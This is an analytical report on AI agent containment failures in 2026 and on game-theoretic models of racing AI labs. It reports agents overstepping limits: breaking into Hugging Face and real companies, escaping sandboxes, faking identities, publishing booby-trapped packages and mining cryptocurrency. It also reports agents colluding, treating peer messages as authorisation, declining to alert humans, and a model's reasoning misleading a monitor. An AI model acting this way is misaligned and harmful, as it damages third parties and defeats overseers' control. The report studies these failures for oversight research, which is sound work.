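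Messages from other agents led agents that had been cheating individually to work together. Around 1,200 agents used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90 per cent joined it. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to cooperating with agents they had no permission to contact. One agent paused because attacking Hugging Face looked unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

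Some agents refused to take part. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but went ahead, one of them reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent trying to. One of the agents that considered it reasoned that there was no user to notify.

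These runs also lacked the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's products. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, these could cut such attacks more than a hundredfold. OpenAI does not publish the underlying rates, and it attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to Codex's in another.

A hundredfold reduction would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to roughly seven. The number could be lower, because many agents joined only after finding others already attacking. But a single agent discovered the first way into Hugging Face's files, and hundreds then copied it, so even a few attackers could have been enough to break in. OpenAI had a way to make the attack much less likely and was already using it for customers.

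### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts. By the second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI estimated covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then gave them a much larger set. To check its coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 99 of them to agents whose transcripts they held. Their picture of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is therefore fairly complete.

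The investigators' interpretation is less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too many for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also could not query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

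OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

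The gaps in the outside investigation matter more for the race explanation. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it investigated the incident and what it planned to change. The period they examined began on 26 June, after the signs in May, and they saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. Outsiders therefore have strong evidence about the agents' behaviour, but have to rely almost entirely on OpenAI for what its staff knew and decided.

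### Missing details about the human decisions

Thin staffing is a plausible explanation for some of the mistakes. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and 5 July was the day after a US national holiday. But OpenAI does not disclose how many people were on call on 27 June, what they specialised in or what other work they had, and it does not mention the timing of the alerts as a factor. The same staff might have given the same advice on a weekday.

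OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, so it had no launch date, and a rush to release it is an unlikely explanation for the restart. The company may still have needed the results by a certain date for another purpose, such as planning the next model or setting safeguards for one it did intend to release. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators mention such a deadline or state what effect a week's delay would have had.

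The decision to resume on 7 July is perhaps the most important thing left unexplained. OpenAI writes only that evaluations resumed once its repairs were in place. Wijk and colleagues add that the company "gave approval" to restart, but don't say who gave it. Nobody has published what the people who approved the restart knew about the events of May and June, whether anyone proposed waiting, or why the first experiments after a compromise were so large. The known facts fit a team under pressure to catch up with a rival, but they also fit a team that believed it had solved the problem.

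Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out another omission, the exact prompt OpenAI gave its agents. Wijk and colleagues describe part of it, in which OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified weakness and claimed they would fail if they used another approach. The full wording would help outsiders judge whether the researchers had also set clear limits on which computers the agents could access. OpenAI did not respond to Forlini's question about the prompt. The company was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings when it published its technical report.

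## Other reported containment failures

The Hugging Face break-in was one of many containment failures that came to light in 2026. Others involved models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Some models got past a working barrier, while others used a connection that somebody had left open. Competition may have contributed more to one kind of failure than the other, because skipping a quick network check is a different mistake from training a reckless model.

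### Two early cases

In a technical report at the end of 2025, the Alibaba-affiliated team said that during reinforcement learning its agent, ROME, had begun mining cryptocurrency on the chips meant for training and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of any task it had been given. The activity triggered firewall alerts, and staff at first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or a wrong network setting. When the alerts continued, staff compared them with the training records and traced the activity to the agent.

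In April 2026, Anthropic described a test in which it had told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was meant to allow access to only a few approved services. The model found a way onto the wider internet and emailed the researcher, as instructed. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

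Anthropic calls such behaviour "reckless", meaning that it ignores explicit or common-sense safety limits. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's safety documentation, says that the most severe incidents all involved earlier versions of the model. The notes also point out that people have a natural incentive to supervise a more capable model less, because it is more productive when left alone. A developer with no competitors would have the same incentive.

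### One contractor and four AI companies

The company Irregular builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real organisations from its test environments. The models were supposed to work offline, breaking into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a flag, but a wrong setting gave them internet access.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its four cases involved seven runs, each with between 10 and 34 hours of active work:

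- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so failed because of another wrong setting, this time in Anthropic's own software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into an unrelated machine and read someone's personal information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
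- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on a 24-hour timer. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems, but stopped once it recognised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

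OpenAI's case resembled the one with Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such incidents on his blog, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the fictional target's name accidentally matched a real web address. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the other company's internal systems. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, during a test in which the fictional company also shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) adds that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as a real company.

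Some of these models may have been doing the same exercise. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Opus 4.7 also found user accounts on the real company's system that other AI agents appeared to have created, although parallel runs of Claude could have created them.

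It is less clear who should have noticed the open connection. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and accepted that either could have checked. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) did not accept that the contractor's mistake absolved Meta, and questioned Meta's own sandboxing, its live monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

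Four rivals made the same mistake within a few months. A shared supplier explains most of this more simply than pressure on the whole industry does, since one badly configured environment was enough to expose all of its customers. But the shared supplier doesn't explain why none of the four caught the problem before its model attacked somebody. They may have been in too much of a hurry to check, or each may have assumed that a specialist firm had already done so.

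### An open connection on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately opened the network connection in its tests so that models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

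Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The gap suggests that the choice of model mattered, but the nine runs probably overstate how often Mythos 5 would have misbehaved by itself, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when unusual data transfers set off a general alarm. Staff ended every run within about an hour. Nobody had been monitoring the test as it ran. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. AISI has no model to sell, so its case is a useful comparison for testing whether competitive pressure explains safety lapses.

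### Training runs and routine work

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When OpenAI's search tool did not find the answer, the model looked for another route to the internet, found one through a network service that engineers had not fully sealed, and put its questions to a public chatbot. 程 reports that the monitoring system raised its most serious alert about 12 minutes after the model first got a reply from outside, and that a person was investigating three minutes later.

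The run should then have stopped automatically, but the mechanism failed and staff were confused about whether it had worked. The model kept going for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI also discovered that models had made similar attempts before, and that its monitors had ranked some of them as less serious than they were. It found, too, that a system for detecting this kind of traffic had excluded the training environment involved.

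OpenAI had strengthened its defences after the Hugging Face break-in. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those upgrades proved insufficient and the company paused training again. It had fixed part of the problem, since the alert came well within its 30-minute target. In June, staff had looked at a warning and let the run continue. In September, they had a rule for stopping the run and a tool meant to do it, but apparently had not made sure the tool worked.

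*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that lost its approved connection and probed cloud services to try to reach the internet.

Anthropic reported a milder group of cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The New York Times, which Willison quotes, reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, none of which were processed. Fortune reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and that the police learned of it two months later. Anthropic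 considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, "contractor" means that an outside company ran or supplied the test environment.

| Case | Kind of operator | Limit that failed | Barrier defeated or open | Safeguards off | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-affiliated team, ROME | Company | Network limits in training | Got round | Training run | Firewall alerts |
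| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Company | Network limits in a sandbox | Defeated, on request | Early internal version | Email from the model |
| Anthropic, four cases | Contractor | Network setting | Open | Yes, but safety training kept | Anthropic's search of old transcripts |
| OpenAI, real website | Contractor | Network setting | Open | Not disclosed | OpenAI's statement |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Contractor | Network setting | Open | Apparently reduced | Press report and Meta's statement |
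| Google, Gemini | Contractor | Network setting | Open | Not disclosed | Press report, four months later |
| AISI | Government body | Scope of the test | Open on purpose | Yes | General security monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Company | Network limits and automatic stop | Got round | Training run | Live monitoring |
| Anthropic, October report | Company | Restrictions on website use | Mostly got round | Not disclosed | Anthropic's investigation |

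The connection was open in five of the nine rows, but four of those five trace back to one contractor, Irregular. Careless configuration looks like the main problem if each row is counted separately. If we count the Irregular rows as one, the connection was open in only two of six, and in the other four a model got past some kind of restriction. Neither count is wrong, but the first includes Irregular's error four times.

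### Why counts mislead

The number of reported cases depends on how many failures happened, what share of them the operator found and what share it disclosed:

reported cases = failures × share found × share disclosed

Suppose one company has 10 failures, finds eight of them and publishes all eight. A second company has 40 failures, finds four and publishes two. The second company looks safer because it reports a quarter as many failures as the first, although it had four times as many.

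Anthropic might have reported nothing in July if OpenAI had not made its own disclosure. It started searching its 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Staff found the January incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set that the first search had missed.

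Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic's count of serious cases is therefore fairly believable, if one trusts Claude to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it, and that almost no other developer could afford a search on this scale.

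Outsiders found several of OpenAI's cases first. Researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Further searches identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own records and also found unauthorised edits. A week after Nolan's article, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). The AI Incident Database also lists a case from June in which an OpenAI agent accessed non-public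 parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal while researching public spending on medicines.

Google's case shows how much counts of reported incidents depend on disclosure. Irregular says it notified all the labs concerned in late July, but Google confirmed its three break-ins only on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal was about to report them. Google's reason for not disclosing them earlier was that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. Until then, a ranking of the large developers by reported incidents would have placed Google among the safest.

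The incident rates that AISI and Anthropic reported don't show which organisation was more careful, because they were measured differently. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic's first search found break-ins in one run in 23,500. AISI gave its agents open internet access in every run and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic's figure includes many runs in which the model may have had no internet access.

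### How Anthropic changed its mind

In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on "a harness and operational failure", and less on the models' alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. The company thought Claude had believed, arguably with good reason, that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. By 31 August it was describing an operational security failure and two problems in the models. In September it withdrew the July explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

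One of the two problems is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during its attack and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 per cent of its actions.

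The other problem is recklessness. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it kept attacking outside the sandbox just as often, in about 45 per cent of replays. It gave up the plan only when a message stated outright that the computer was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated version of the library to attack instead.

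Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, it measured how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
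| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also caused severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so it is hard to know what either would do on the real internet. The comparison between models is more informative than any single figure, since they all faced the same kind of task. However, versions of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had broken into real systems, even though both models had some of the lower rates. A model that usually behaves well will still have many opportunities to do harm when a developer repeats a test thousands of times.

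The ranking also changes with the task. In a separate set of simulations, Anthropic gave the models software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst, but its chart shows a rate of 70 per cent for an older model, Sonnet 4.6.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

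There is a good case for blaming the test environments. Anthropic still believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Axios corrected its report, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to clarify that the models had not "escaped". On NPR, Huo (2026) likewise attributed Meta's case to human error. The Next Web faults the evaluation supply chain, where companies deliberately remove a model's restraints in places with weaker controls than anyone had assumed.

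Anthropic's experiments give this view some support, because small changes to the set-up greatly changed the models' behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and gave it an approved way to abandon a broken task, it always used it within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. It acted against the company in about 69 per cent of replays. That rate fell to 23 per cent when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and to zero when the operator directly prohibited it.

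Other evidence better supports blaming the models. At AISI, agents broke the rules even in runs where they had the instructions they needed, although in some runs the task prompt misled them into believing that no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI's September model had a harmless search task and a tool for doing it. In Anthropic's simulations, the share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12 to 82 per cent across models, which a fault in the environment alone can't explain.

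A badly behaved model can also weaken the precautions around it. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack and inserted a reminder of the permitted targets. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder had come three turns earlier. A boundary stated only at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore be weaker than it looks. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

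I would not treat the two explanations as rivals.

Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and a model that stopped at the first sign of a real company might have prevented them too. The connection was open because nobody made a check that would have taken very little time, whereas the models' behaviour came from decisions about training, where haste could do more damage. Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, but it suspects that flawed training environments were partly responsible for its models' recklessness. When it deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that rewarded cheating, that model attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the production models tested did so.

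Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to Anthropic's employees, who have permission to share confidential information. That is a broader remit than the outside investigators had at OpenAI.

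## Why racing developers might take less care

A developer that wants to avoid a disaster may still have good reason to skip a safety test if it has rivals. Suppose a lab is competing for a prize worth 100, such as the leading position in a market. Skipping the test raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but also raises the chance of a disaster, in which the lab would lose 100, by 4 points. Skipping the test therefore brings an expected gain of 0.10 × 100 = 10 and an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4, so the lab skips it.

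If the lab had no rivals, it would get the prize in any case, and finishing sooner would be worth only 2, perhaps because sales would start a little earlier. Since 2 is less than 4, the lab would run the test. The race explanation is true of this lab, because with less competition it would have taken the precaution.

But a lab without rivals also skips the test if finishing sooner is worth 5 to it, perhaps because its investors are impatient or its chips are expensive to rent. This lab would skip the test with or without competition, so removing competition would not help. During a race, the two labs would behave the same way. To tell them apart, we would have to know how much finishing sooner would be worth to each lab without its rivals.

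If two racing labs both skip the test, neither is more likely to win than before, and each takes on an extra expected loss of 4. Yet neither wants to be the only one to resume testing, since it would give up 10 to avoid that loss of 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the employees hoped to escape with their letter.

So far the example has counted only the lab's own losses. If a disaster would also cost outsiders 400, the full expected cost of skipping the test is 0.04 × 500 = 20, twice what the racing lab gains. Outsiders bear 16 of that. Their share is a hazard externality, a risk that the developer creates but does not count because it falls on others. A lab without rivals has the same reason to ignore this risk.

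### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

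A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

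s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they take less care when there are more of them or they are more hostile to each other. They take more care when μ is large, because reducing safety then has less effect on who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the risk was always lowest when the teams had no information. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2.

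| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Chance that the race ends in disaster.*

Two teams that don't know either team's capabilities take every precaution, because cutting corners probably won't decide the race. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Its precautions therefore grow with its lead, from almost none when the rival is right behind to complete safety when the lead is at least e. In this model, the danger that public information creates in close races outweighs its benefit in lopsided ones.

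The later paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* limits this result. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, discovering that a rival is far away has a larger benefit. The race in the original model is as decisive as possible, since the highest score always wins. The market for AI models is probably less decisive, because a customer can switch to a better model next month.

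The model also assumes that a disaster harms all firms equally, which was not true of the break-ins of 2026. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumption comes from giving every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed an outside company much more than it harmed OpenAI's competitors. A developer has less reason to prevent harm to an outside company than a disaster that would end its own business, so the model may overstate how much care a racing lab would take over its sandboxes.

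### Three reasons to hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the labs' speed is due to competition between them. The model, from November, covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs puts 5 per cent of its computing power into safety research, chooses what share to put into making models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three labs.

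The labs in this model have three reasons to hurry. They discount future income, so income is worth more to them the sooner it arrives. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss (the hazard externality). A lab that arrives earlier is also more likely to win a commercial prize (the contest).

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all labs, the answer is just the discount rate, r. For a racing lab it is:

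N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 7.5 per cent a month and π = 0.5. The racing lab's hurdle is then 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the total, the externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

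| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Externality removed, contest kept | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed, externality kept | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the difference the contest explains depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the way to the risk under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the whole reduction. The two forces strengthen each other because a lab that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize.

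Gan also ran the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower risk level, the hazard externality matters more on average than the contest. Anyone who quotes only the 91 per cent figure is using the order and the risk level that make competition look most important.

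### What Gan assumed about speed

These results are not evidence that labs race. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest, κ, to produce that share. Discounting and the externality could account for only a small part of that speed, so the contest had to account for the rest. If real labs went just as fast because their managers thought the danger was slight, the same procedure would still attribute most of their speed to the contest.

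Gan's paper describes its numbers as an illustrative scenario. The figures of 18 months and 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A real test would need an independent measure of what a head start is worth to a lab.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed danger. As the danger falls, slowing down becomes less worthwhile and the contest explains less. With a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first closes only 35 per cent of the gap. Below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the externality would lead labs to exceed the assumed speed even if they gained nothing by arriving first. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

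The more serious limitation for explaining safety lapses is that no lab in this model chooses how careful to be. The share spent on safety stays at 5 per cent whether the labs race or not, so the 18 and 69 months measure only a change in speed. Racing explains safety lapses only if people who go faster also leave out precautions they would otherwise have taken.

### Audits that leave speed alone

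In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that such an agreement would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up.

In the model, safety improvements even give labs a reason to go faster. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 per cent. Gan also supposes that audits make safety research 25 per cent more productive. The risk would fall to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same speed, but it falls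 only to 66 per cent because they speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

A cut from 75 to 54 per cent would still be a very large benefit, and the model may undervalue audits for preventing containment failures because it treats safety as research that accumulates over months. An auditor who discovers that a test environment is connected to the internet can prevent a break-in the same day, however fast the lab is moving. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

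One lab can achieve little by limiting its own speed. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about 27 per cent as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. But a lab could easily defeat this by holding back a discovery for a few months.

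### More rivals, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In the model, the more firms there are, the more of the industry's resources go into speed, and the higher the risk.

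Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that stayed out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This might explain why some company leaders warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. A sincere belief that their own company is the most careful might also explain it.

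In the same model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Simply limiting developers' resources may therefore not reduce the risk. UChicago Harris also reports a more hopeful view of restraint than Gan's. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its rivals should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because every firm would like its rivals to believe such a promise while it quietly carries on as before.

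Gan's results for adding labs are less clear-cut. If each lab's share of the total hazard shrinks as others join, going from two labs to three raises capability research from 11 to 50 per cent of computing power, and a fourth lab raises it to the 95 per cent ceiling. If every lab remains as dangerous as before, adding labs does not necessarily make each one go faster, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

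### When rivals hold back

Competition does not always lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

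Which they do depends on the danger. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. With λ for the effective rate of disaster when both firms race from the safety threshold:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium
- if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or pace themselves
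- if λ is above (1 − g)α, only pacing survives.

For α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

When the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing than they would by agreeing to slow down, though slowing down might benefit everyone else. They are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger is moderate, both would prefer to pace themselves, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too, but that loss is enough to make it race. When the danger is high, a leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does.

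In the middle range, the same two firms, with the same profits and the same danger, could be careful or reckless depending on what each expects the other to do. This complicates the race explanation, because we could not predict whether a lab would be careful just from knowing that it had a strong competitor.

By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players will race however large the catastrophe might be. The two papers probably disagree because they differ on whether a firm can reduce the danger by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the risk depends on the leader's technology. If a rival will release an equally dangerous system anyway, a firm that holds back loses the prize without making anyone safer.

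An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), also considers how far a firm would go if its rival never got started. Unless the technology is too dangerous from the beginning, even this firm accepts some danger, because each step earns more than it risks. Competition can push the technology further, but how much further varies. In an example with two manufacturers whose technology lowers their costs, a lone firm stops at a level of 0.511 and competitors stop at 0.588 at most, about 15 per cent higher. If the firms instead compete for shares of a prize, then under one set of parameters the lone firm stops at about 1.9 and competitors at 3.5 at most, more than 80 per cent higher.

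Secrecy makes restraint harder in both papers. A firm that stops wants its rival to notice and stop too, but if the rival finds out too slowly, both may continue until there is a disaster. A company can also build a lead with internal models that its rival cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by tracking progress inside the labs. Information was dangerous in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, but teams in that model learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, while these firms can watch each other and respond. Information about a rival's strength may encourage a race even as information about its restraint helps to prevent one.

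### When competition need not reduce care

Liability can make a racing lab careful by making it pay for harm to others. In the opening example, the lab would run the test if a disaster cost it more than 250, since 4 per cent of 250 is 10. It already stands to lose 100, so a court would have to award more than 150 in damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should itself lead firms to invest considerably in safety against many types of accident, but that AI firms neglect catastrophic risks.

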